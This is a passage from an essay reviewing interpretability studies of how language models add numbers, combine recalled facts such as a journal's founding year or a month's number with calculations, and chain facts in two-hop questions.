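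Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. They chose the types after looking at the neurons and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%, which makes the figure less impressive. Their interventions are better evidence. For each problem, they used its numbers to predict which neurons should help, then switched those neurons off. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules.

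Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the matching problems from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still got most of them right, partly because several other rules supported the same answer. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. So the model seems to fail because its rules are imprecise, not because it has too few of them.

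The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training, from step 23,000, the earliest stage they found at which it did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. If Pythia had first memorised whole sums and later replaced them with rules, switching off these neurons should have done much less damage at the earlier stages. Pythia could still have memorised sums before step 23,000.

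### Rules or rotations

Much of the difference between these accounts is in how they describe the neurons, which look like separate rules in one study and like readings from a few dials in the other. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 also responds to one position on the dial of 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 covers a stretch of the steady climb, or an arc of a large circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to complete 80% of the sums. When they replaced the inputs of these neurons with smooth curves based on the four cycles, the model kept about three-quarters of its performance with the real inputs.

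The accounts conflict over how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. The Clock algorithm uses one formula for every pair of numbers, while a set of rules uses different neurons for different cases. Finding a helix for the sum can't settle this, because a table of one-digit sums would also produce one. For 6+9, looking up the answer and moving to position 5 on the dial of 10 ends in the same place as rotating nine steps from position 6.

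Accuracy also doesn't show whether the models use an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a true algorithm would get every sum right, and these models don't, but a model that rotated imprecise vectors would also make mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark think models use circles because of this noise, since preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added along the straight line alone.

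The Claude circuit fits the rules account somewhat better at this step, because it contains lookup features for particular pairs of digits. Ameisen and colleagues also found important features that the four cycles can't describe, which respond to numbers starting with certain digits, such as 9 or 95. But they treat the circular account as complementary to their own, and both accounts include a split between rough size and exact last digit. They also studied a different model, so GPT-J could still be using a rotation.

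On both accounts, the model computes 36+59 rather than recalling a stored answer. A neuron that responds to a range of results contributes to many different sums, and so does a dial.

### Removing the weights behind memorised text

One experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing parts of a model's weights that it used to recite memorised text also made its arithmetic worse.

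They chose what to remove by measuring curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move slightly in some direction. If a thousand texts all depend on one direction, each with a curvature of 1, the average curvature is 1. If only one of those texts, a memorised one, depends on another direction, with a curvature of 100, the average is only 0.1 because the other 999 add nothing. Directions that only a few texts depend on therefore tend to be at the bottom when ranked by average curvature.

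For a large model, calculating this exactly is not feasible. Merullo and colleagues approximated it by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ is a direction in the layer's input, uᵢ is a direction in its output, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. They estimated the curvature of each part as λᵢμⱼ. Here μⱼ measures how active the input direction is on average, and λᵢ measures how much the prediction error depends on the output direction. They calculated both from about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text.

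They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data are public. In three late MLP layers, they kept the highest-curvature parts that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The edited model completed 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell to 16.1%.

Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

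| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, it fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a larger relative drop than on any of the mathematics tests in the table. Accuracy at evaluating expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

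In one GSM8K problem, about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original. It correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that a model of this size memorised its sums, but they also suggest that precise calculation may need weights that the model rarely uses for anything else. They say they can only speculate about which explanation is right.

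The curvature measure makes the second explanation quite plausible. A part of the weights gets a low score if ordinary text rarely activates it. Most text contains few sums, and only a small fraction of those involve 6 plus 9, so a lookup feature for that pair could score low even though it helps with every such sum. The edit removes rarely used parts, whether they store a single answer or belong to a general method.

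The results for facts fit this explanation. The edit barely affected recall of the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but cut recall of company chief executives by 78%. Both types are stored, so the gap can't be explained by one being stored and the other computed. The ranking of these types by how common they are is only approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

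Another comparison in the paper also shows that a model can lose much of its memorised text and keep most of its arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues tested an existing method, BalancedSubnet, that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. It reduced recitation of the training passages to 6.0% and damaged the model's general ability to predict text about as much as the paper's own method did, but accuracy on GSM8K fell only to 61.0%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the edited model still recited 60% of the historical quotations, so BalancedSubnet removed a much narrower range of memorised material.

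The pattern across tasks also makes sense if addition combines recalled parts. To evaluate a logical expression, a model gets all the values from the prompt and needs only a few general rules, but to add 36 and 59, it has to retrieve from its weights that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. In that respect, addition resembles answering a factual question from memory, so it's not surprising that an edit that damages one also damages the other.

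The edited model's mistakes could help distinguish the explanations. If the edit deleted a lookup feature for 6 plus 9, the model should do badly on all of 36+59, 46+29 and 16+79. If it deleted separately stored sums, those three would have no reason to fail together. The two-digit additions and subtractions that Merullo and colleagues used would suit this test. The total of 220 sheep has the right last digit and the wrong tens digit. Damage to the size estimate might produce that error, but one mistake is far too little evidence.

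## How a recalled number enters a calculation

Unlike a plain sum, a citation to volume 36 of *Polymer* gives only one of the two numbers to be added. A model that calculates the year must recall the other, 1959 (the year before the first volume), from its parameters. That number must also reach the addition circuit in a form the circuit can use.

### Dating volume 36

Lindsey and colleagues found the journal case while looking at texts that activate Claude 3.5 Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature. The feature was active in many places with no visible sum, including citations in academic papers. One passage, about making porous polymers, ends with a citation to *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837. The model predicted the year as 1995.

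The researchers traced this prediction and found five features they recognised from plain sums. They also found two other groups of features, one representing journals that began around 1960 and the other representing journals that began in a year ending in 0.

These two groups fit the addition circuit well, because it handles rough size and last digit separately. If a single label for 1960 had represented the founding date, the model would first have had to split it into those two parts.

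The journal began in 1960, but the lookup feature is for a last digit of 9 because the sum starts from 1959. The model may not need a separate step to subtract 1 from 1960. If the features for "began in a year ending in 0" feed directly into the lookup feature for a 9, that connection accounts for the difference. This would work for any journal that started at volume 1 and published one volume a year.

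Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the lookup feature in the original model. This had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but it affected the later features for the sum and the output enough to change the year. When they replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new year ends in 8, the correct last digit for 9 plus 9, so the result is as specific as the change from Austin to Sacramento.

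The same lookup feature is active in two tables. One lists the start and end times of astronomical observations but not their durations, so the model has to work out from the earlier rows that each lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The next observation starts at 6 minutes past the hour, and the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. The other table shows a company's monthly costs, which have reached $26,880 and are rising by about $9,000 a month. The model predicts $35,820 as the next figure, and the feature is active there because 26 and 9 make 35.

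The tables are good evidence that the model uses the same feature for many different inputs, which is part of what distinguishes computing an answer from retrieving a stored one. They are weaker evidence about recall, because the prompt contains everything the model needs for these two sums. Of the three examples, only the citation requires a number from the model's parameters.

### Could the model also have stored 1995?

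We can't tell how often the model dates citations this way, because the journal case comes from a single prompt and was traced through an imitation network that often gives no clear diagram.

Lindsey and colleagues also leave open what triggers the addition. Before the circuit can start, the model has to identify the text as a citation, select the volume number instead of the page number, and retrieve the founding date. It must also avoid outputting 1960 just because it has recalled that date.

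Their trace of a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3 suggests how a model might do this last part. By default, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to answer 9. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also feed the next step, and the model answers 27. Something similar may happen with the founding date, but the journal experiments didn't test it.

The change to 1998 tests only the last digit. The model could have got the decade from somewhere else, such as the papers from 1995 and 1996 cited in the same passage. If it did, and the altered feature favoured numbers ending in 8, it would answer 1998 whether or not it had added 36 to 1959. The evidence that the decade comes from the founding date is the diagram, in which features for journals from around 1960 contribute to the answer.

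The swap also can't rule out a stored year that normally helps to produce 1995, because the feature that Lindsey and colleagues switched on favours another digit and could have outweighed the stored year. The suppression experiment is more useful here. If 1995 were strongly stored, the model should still predict it without the lookup feature, but the prediction changed. However, in the Dallas experiments, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. If they did the same here, they may have pushed the model away from numbers ending in 5 instead of just removing one source of support for them.

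A better experiment would change the founding date and compare often-cited volumes with rarely cited ones. Suppose researchers replaced the features for *Polymer*'s founding date with those of a journal that began in 1973. If the model calculates the year of volume 36, its answer should become 1972 + 36 = 2008, which differs from the original answer in both decade and last digit.

If the answer stayed at 1995, the rarely cited volumes could show whether the model had stored the year or used a backup copy of the founding date, which Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg's results make possible. A backup copy of the founding date should protect every volume, while a stored year should mainly protect volumes that appear often in the training data. If volume 9 were rarely cited, the predictions would be:

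| How the model gets the year | Volume 36, often cited | Volume 9, rarely cited |
|---|---|---|
| It adds, using the changed date | 2008 | 1981 |
| It stores the years of often-cited volumes and adds for the rest | 1995 | 1981 |
| It adds, using a backup copy of the old date | 1995 | 1968 |

If several routes contribute at once, the experiment would show partial shifts in the probabilities of these years.

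Journals with irregular numbering offer a test that needs no intervention. Suppose a journal began in 1960 but published two volumes in 1970. Its volume 36 then came out in 1994, but adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. A model that answers 1994 may have stored the year. It could also have learned a founding date one year too early and added 36 to 1958. The same method would give the right year for every later volume. Testing volumes from before 1970 would reveal this, since the model would date them a year too early.

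### Adding six months to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied a similar calculation in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using hundreds of calendar questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The prompt doesn't say that August is the eighth month, so if the model adds numbers, it has to recall the 8.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the research company Goodfire's summary of its own work, describes how Llama finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so a model could also get from August to February by rotating half a turn, without using numbers.

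Feucht and colleagues tested the model on every month with offsets from 1 to 24. It answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% when the total was higher. These mistakes suggest that the model doesn't find the answer by rotating around a circle of months, since four months after November should then be no harder than four months after January.

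To find where the addition happens, the researchers searched for small groups of directions in the residual stream that carried a particular item, such as the starting month. They then copied the values along those directions from one prompt into another, for example from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the directions carried the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October.

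At the last token, this kind of swap worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could swap the answer instead. So this MLP seems to combine the month with the offset. The search gave very similar results for days of the week, hours of the day and plain sums.

This evidence calls for caution because the method searches for directions that produce the expected effect. Liu and Chen showed that this kind of search can succeed by activating pathways that a model doesn't normally use.

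The next experiment is more convincing because the researchers hadn't trained the search to produce the experiment's result. They used the directions they had found separately for each task to copy values from one task to another. When they copied the result of 6+8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. It did this about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months.

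Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, tended to produce 14. Across all the month questions, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted total in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions, because the totals are always small.

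These totals also contained information that the final answers don't. Adding two months to January or to a total of 13 leads to March, but the plain sums should be 3 and 15. The model did give different numbers in such cases. If it had gone straight to March by rotating around a circle of 12 months, there would have been no reason for the vectors at this stage to distinguish the totals.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Every neuron the researchers found important for a calendar task was also among these 28, except one for hours. Goodfire suggests that models share components in this way because their parameters are limited, but the experiments didn't test that explanation.

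Feucht and colleagues also tried to control the model's answer through the circles that represent numbers. They used plain sums to find circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and so on, then changed the model's position on those circles while it answered calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This generally worked, but only after they multiplied the circles' normal radius by 10.

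Such a large change could well put the model in a state that never occurs on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues raised the same concern about the Claude experiments. Feucht and colleagues say the size of the change may mean that the circles alone can't fully override later steps, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". The copying experiments provide better evidence because they use values from real prompts at their normal size.

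### Right totals and wrong months

Llama often adds correctly and still gives the wrong month. For "twenty months after October", the total is 30 and the answer is June. Feucht and colleagues took questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied the totals from them into plain sums. The right total appeared in 63% of cases. So for many of these questions, the model seems to fail when it converts the total into a month.

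It is unclear how Llama makes that conversion. It could subtract 12 as often as necessary, or it could have learned that 14 goes with February, 15 with March and so on. Accuracy was 100% for totals up to 12, 68% in the next cycle of 12 and 31% in the one after that. A table of stored pairs could produce this pattern if larger totals are rare in the training text. Llama was also worse at explicit questions about remainders, such as (6 + 8) mod 12, than at questions about months, which makes a general method of taking remainders less likely. But its wrong answers for large totals were often off by a consistent amount, which a table of separate entries wouldn't obviously produce.

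In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on totals up to 96, where its overall accuracy was only 36.3%. They trained a small set of extra weights to make the circles for the starting month and the offset more regular, without training on the right answers. They used only questions with totals up to 24, but accuracy over the full range rose to 73.3%. Ordinary training on the answers to the same questions raised it to 71.9%.

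Irregular circles do not seem to have caused most of the original mistakes. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose by just one point, to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed the most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must also have changed something else that improved accuracy. The small gain from the circles fits the earlier finding that many mistakes come after the addition, since a model that can't convert 30 into June won't benefit much from a clearer representation of 10 and 20.

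### Facts a model can state but not use

Llama's success with small totals is surprising given earlier experiments with birthdays. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models could recall a person's birth date almost perfectly but struggled to say whether the month was even or odd. The models did much better when they wrote down the month first.

The researchers trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each biography gave a birth date, a university, a field of study and three other facts. The main model had 12 layers and was trained on five versions of each biography, with different wording and the sentences in random order. After training, it correctly produced nearly 100% of the birth dates and 98% of the fields of study.

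Next, they trained the model to answer questions about up to half of the people and tested it on the other half. Its training data included the test group's biographies but not these questions about them. Some questions were about birth months, and others were about fields of study. The researchers gave each of 100 fields an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, which the model had to learn from the questions.

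These are the results after training on questions about 50,000 people:

| Question | Guessing | Answering directly | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person's birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Is one person's birth month later in the year than another's? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when the field's score is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
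| Does one person's field have a higher score than another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model's accuracy at judging whether a person's birth month was even rose from 60.4% after training on questions about 2,500 people to 95.3% after 50,000. Allen-Zhu and Li emphasise how inefficient this is, since there are only 12 months to sort into two groups. But the people in the test were not in the training questions, so the model did eventually learn an operation that it could apply to a silently recalled month. Comparisons between fields of study stayed close to chance in a larger experiment, even with 2.5 million training examples, an average of 250 for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of fields.

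Poor recall can't explain the gap, because the model could recall nearly all the facts. Extra practice at recalling them made little difference to how well it answered the later questions.

Another version of the experiment also rules out the possibility that the model never learned to compare or subtract the scores. In this version, the training examples included the written-out facts half of the time. When asked for the difference between two scores, the model was right 98.4% of the time if it wrote the two fields first and 1.2% if it answered directly. It had learned the scores and how to subtract them, but it couldn't apply this knowledge to fields it recalled without writing them down.

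Accuracy depended on writing the right fact before the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the extra forward passes alone would help by adding meaningless words before the answer, and saw no noticeable improvement. In another test, the model wrote the correct birth month 91% of the time. If it always answered correctly in those cases and guessed in the rest, it would score 91 + 9 × 0.5 = 95.5%. Its actual score was 94.2%.

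*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that extra tokens can help models answer simple factual questions, partly by allowing more computation and partly because related facts can help them recall the right one. Those benefits mostly came from better recall. The birthday models could already recall the facts, which may be why meaningless words didn't help them.

A model that could give a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", sometimes failed when asked only for the year. The biographies always put the month and day first, so the model may have learned to produce the year only after writing them. A model that can recite a journal's full launch date might likewise have trouble recalling just the year for a calculation.

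### Why the journal might be easier than a birthday

One difference is how many facts the model must recall. To date a journal volume, it recalls one number and reads the other in the prompt, but to compare two people, it must recall two facts. This probably makes comparisons harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did badly when asked to divide one person's score by 5.

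A second possibility is that the model recalls the fact too late to use it in the calculation. In a lecture on the work of Lindsey and colleagues, Joshua Batson, who leads Anthropic's work on circuits, points out that a model may be able to do two steps separately but not in sequence, because the components for the second step are in earlier layers than those for the first. When the model writes "October", the next forward pass can use the word from the first layer onwards. "August" in the calendar questions is also available from the first layer, so Llama has many layers to find the 8 before layer 18.

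The birthday models had fewer layers, although Allen-Zhu and Li report the same pattern in models 5.5 times as large. They also found that models could learn to give a recalled birth month as a number, such as 10 for October, without writing the month first. So a model can recall a month and convert it to a number in one pass, even if it struggles to do anything further with that number.

Llama and Claude had also seen vast amounts of arithmetic in training, while the birthday models had seen only biographies and questions about them. This could explain why the birthday models needed so many examples. But even the models that had learned to subtract using written facts failed to do so with recalled ones, so a model needs a connection from the recalled fact to the operation as well as the ability to subtract.

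Citations give a model direct practice at making this connection. Every citation to *Polymer* pairs a volume with a year, so training rewards the model for having a founding date that gives the right year when added to the volume number. The model might even learn 1959 from the citations themselves, as the number to add to each volume, without ever reading when the journal began. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model on birth dates that it had learned from biographies and had never practised using.

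This explanation seems most likely to me because it also fits the gradual improvement on birth months, where practice with some people helped the model answer questions about others. It fits the calendar questions too, since dates in ordinary text often appear both with the word "August" and with the month as a number.

Researchers could test this with a journal whose founding date appears in the training data but whose citations don't. If the model dates the journal's volumes correctly, it can take a fact it learned from a sentence and use it in a sum. If it succeeds only with journals whose citations it has seen, the "founding date" in the *Polymer* case may be a number the model learned specifically for dating volumes. The model would still be computing the answer, but the *Polymer* case would be much weaker evidence about how models use facts in general.

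One could also ask the model when *Polymer* began and check whether the same founding-date features are active. If they aren't, correcting the date it gives when asked directly might not change the years it calculates.

### Rough dates and exact ones

How precisely a model must recall a number depends on the calculation. It may need only a rough idea of two people's birth dates to decide who was born first, but it needs the last digit of a birth year to tell whether the year is even.

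*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found that birth years lie roughly in order along certain directions in a model's activations. Moving the activations along such a direction made the model give an earlier or later year for the same person. A recalled year can therefore behave like a quantity that a calculation could use. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) reports that models also compare numerical properties in linear subspaces of this kind.

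Rough dates could help explain some results Allen-Zhu and Li got with GPT-4 in 2023. They chose celebrities whose birth dates GPT-4 could state 99% of the time and asked it to compare the dates without writing them down. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li think the number of examples in the training data may explain the drop.

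The dates in the second group are also much closer together. If birth dates are spread evenly, two people from a 50-year period are about 17 years apart on average, compared with about 3 years for a 10-year period. A model that compares rough estimates would do worse on the second group even if its training data contained just as much about the people in it. Comparing accuracy on pairs with the same gap between birth dates would separate these explanations.

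### Training models to use stored numbers

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that these difficulties may be inherent to this type of model and hard to overcome by making it larger. Their tests of GPT-4 and Llama 3 ended in 2024, so they don't cover newer models. The improvement on birth months also suggests that the right training can help.

*Physics of Language Models* describes GPT-4 calculating with a recalled number by writing down the steps. Models are usually bad at recalling text backwards. GPT-4, for example, could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, however, it could find the previous verse by recalling the current verse's number, such as 9:5, subtracting 1 to get 9:4, and recalling that verse. Many texts put verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model could recall the number from the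 verse as well as the verse from the number.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) trained models to recall facts in both directions and then to solve large arithmetic problems by linking many facts stored in their parameters, such as how many apples someone had. As the problems got larger, these models lost much less accuracy than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though those two had all the facts in the prompt and could write out long chains of reasoning.

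So models can learn to derive new quantities from stored ones, but the trained models linked these quantities while they were still learning the facts. If a model works out a total during training and stores it, it may later recall the total without doing any addition. Researchers could test this by changing one of the original quantities inside the trained model and checking whether the total changes too.

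## How one recalled fact is used to find another

A model dates a volume of *Polymer* by recalling one number and adding it to another in the prompt. Other questions require it to recall one fact and use it to recall a second. The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" doesn't mention Texas, so a model that works out the answer must first recall which state Dallas is in and then that state's capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Texas, the unstated item in the middle, the bridge entity.

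### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues drew a diagram of how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes this sentence, with two branches. In one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". In the other, features for "capital" activate a group named "say a capital", which makes the names of capital cities more likely. Both branches feed a group named "say Austin", which combines the place from the first branch with the type of answer from the second, much as the addition circuit combines a rough size with a last digit.

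The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features less active but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The earlier swap from Texas to California, which produced Sacramento, shows that the second step works for at least one other state.

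It's hard to tell from these experiments how much the model's shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributes. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes, because both start there. In the California swap, the new state could have outweighed a working shortcut. Setting the Texas features to zero without replacing them would be more informative. Any probability still assigned to Austin would then come from the shortcut, or from parts of the Texas route missing from the diagram.

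### How often models take both steps

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two steps in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first step, researchers took the model's vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", converted it into token scores, and recorded the score for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then repeated this with "Thriller", which Stevie Wonder didn't sing. The score was higher with the right song in about 70% of such comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

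To test the second step, they altered the vector to raise the score for Stevie Wonder further. If the model was using him to find the answer, its predictions should have moved closer to its predictions for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases.

The two tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with the same separate success rates (70% and 60%) would both succeed in about 42% of cases, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. Each test also counted any change in the right direction, however small, as a success.

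The results varied a lot between prompt types. For up to 23% of the types, Yang and colleagues found evidence of both steps in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

Some models newer than Llama 2 can answer a fair number of these questions without writing any steps. A forum post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would connect Tesla with radon, so a model is unlikely to have stored the answer.

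Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly and 34% of those that needed three facts. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly. It did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't always better at this.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) found a similar decline with longer chains. It tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off, using facts from the public database Wikidata. The models could recall every fact in each chain. They answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

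*ImplicitHop* also used artificial networks of linked items. The same three models named an item's direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but an item two links away only 9–40% of the time. Another 12 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern, so making a model larger doesn't seem to remove the difficulty.

A model can answer each of two simple questions correctly but fail when one question combines them. Researchers call this the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the failures vary between subjects and settings, which makes it hard to say how good models are at chaining facts in general. Questions about real people and places make this harder still, because a model may have stored the answer to the combined question and not need to chain the facts.

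### Chains of invented facts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues filtered their questions to reduce the risk that the model had already stored the answers, but this depends on a stand-in for the training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing 693 chains of facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing".

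No earlier text says where Russ's spouse was born, and the researchers put the two facts in separate training documents. A model therefore could not have stored a link from Russ to Showing. It could still guess, so the researchers compared its results with chance. A model that does clearly better than chance must be combining the two facts.

The researchers fine-tuned four finished models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o), which means they trained them further on new material. For 450 of the chains, this material included the two-hop questions with their answers, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. Every question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, because variety helps a model learn the fact itself instead of one sentence.

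The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They could answer new two-hop questions about the 243 chains if they wrote the spouse's name first, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also check how much probability the model gave to the right city. It was about the same as the probability given to a city shuffled in from another question, so the models weren't close to the right answer.

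A larger experiment had a similar result. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used 100,000 invented people and asked questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" The best models recalled single facts about a held-out group with 97% accuracy. But even when a model correctly gave both the friend's name and the friend's birthday, it almost always failed the combined question.

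Balesni and colleagues got a different result when only the first fact was invented. They made 17 sets of about 20 facts each, linking fictional people to real things. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model could already know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it who created Nadia's favourite language.

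Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. Each question required both an invented fact and a real one, so the highest accuracy it could have reached was about 65%, and it combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it recalled both. The rate isn't high, but these correct answers are some of the clearest evidence that a model can chain recalled facts, because no document connects Nadia with Odersky.

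The models also had some success with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of chaining, because training can then link "Russ" directly to "Showing".

### The depth problem

The order of the layers may explain these failures. Batson raised it as a reason why a model may manage two steps separately but not in sequence. Suppose a model stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 but doesn't identify Hay as Russ's spouse until layer 20. Unless it writes "Hay" first, it can answer only if it also stores Hay's birthplace after layer 20.

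Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models. They wrote 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To remove shortcuts, they shortened each prompt to "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and discarded it if the model still answered Yoko Ono. They then compared the prompts a model completed correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

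To see when a model identified John Lennon, researchers copied its vector for "Imagine" into another prompt, replacing a placeholder at the end of a list of names with short descriptions. The model then wrote a description for the copied vector. If it described John Lennon, the vector must have contained information about him. The method found the bridge entity (John Lennon in this example) in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer tended to appear in later layers, at the end of the original prompt.

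In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. The depth problem predicts this delay, but only four of the six models showed one, and in one of them it was just 0.2 layers. In the other two, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly.

Biran and colleagues also tried to correct the wrong answers. They recorded a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted that vector at an earlier layer. The model could then look up facts about John Lennon in layers it had already passed on the first run. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model.

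These results suggest that a model often has the information it needs but retrieves it too late. However, the researchers counted a prompt as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. Some of the successes could therefore be luck, and testing an equal number of arbitrary changes would show how many. Back-patching also gives the model more layers of computation, which may have helped more than access to the facts in the earlier layers.

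Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, could examine the problem more directly because they trained their own model. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained an 8-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. The training data also included many two-hop facts derived from 95% of the single facts. The other 5% were not used in any two-hop fact during training.

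Long after the model had learned its training data, it began to answer new two-hop questions about the 95%, and eventually got almost all of them right. It never learned to answer questions that combined facts from the 5%, even after 2 million training steps.

The researchers traced the circuit and found that the layers up to layer 5 retrieved the bridge entity and the later layers retrieved the answer. The later layers therefore needed their own copy of any fact used as the second step, and they learned one only if the fact had been the second step in a training question. For the 5%, the model still found the right bridge entity by layer 5, but the later layers had no copy of the second fact.

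This is the simplest form of the depth problem, and storing a fact twice takes up extra space. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by making different layers share parameters, so that one copy of each fact served both steps. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a study of a transformer of this type, reports that even a model with the right circuit may not apply it to new facts as expected.

For the second step of a chain, ordinary models might use the deeper backup routes that Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found, although those experiments didn't test two-hop questions.

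The depth problem can't explain all of the failures. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread at random across the layers, the first fact in a chain would be stored in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. A model should then answer about half of the questions, but theirs answered almost none.

The researchers also tried to make Llama 3 8B store the facts in the right order by training only its first 12 layers on the first facts and only the next 12 on the second facts. The model still did little better than chance. This training also made it worse at recalling single facts, so the experiment isn't a perfect test, but the models clearly needed more than the right order. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do this for the chains in its training questions but not for new ones.

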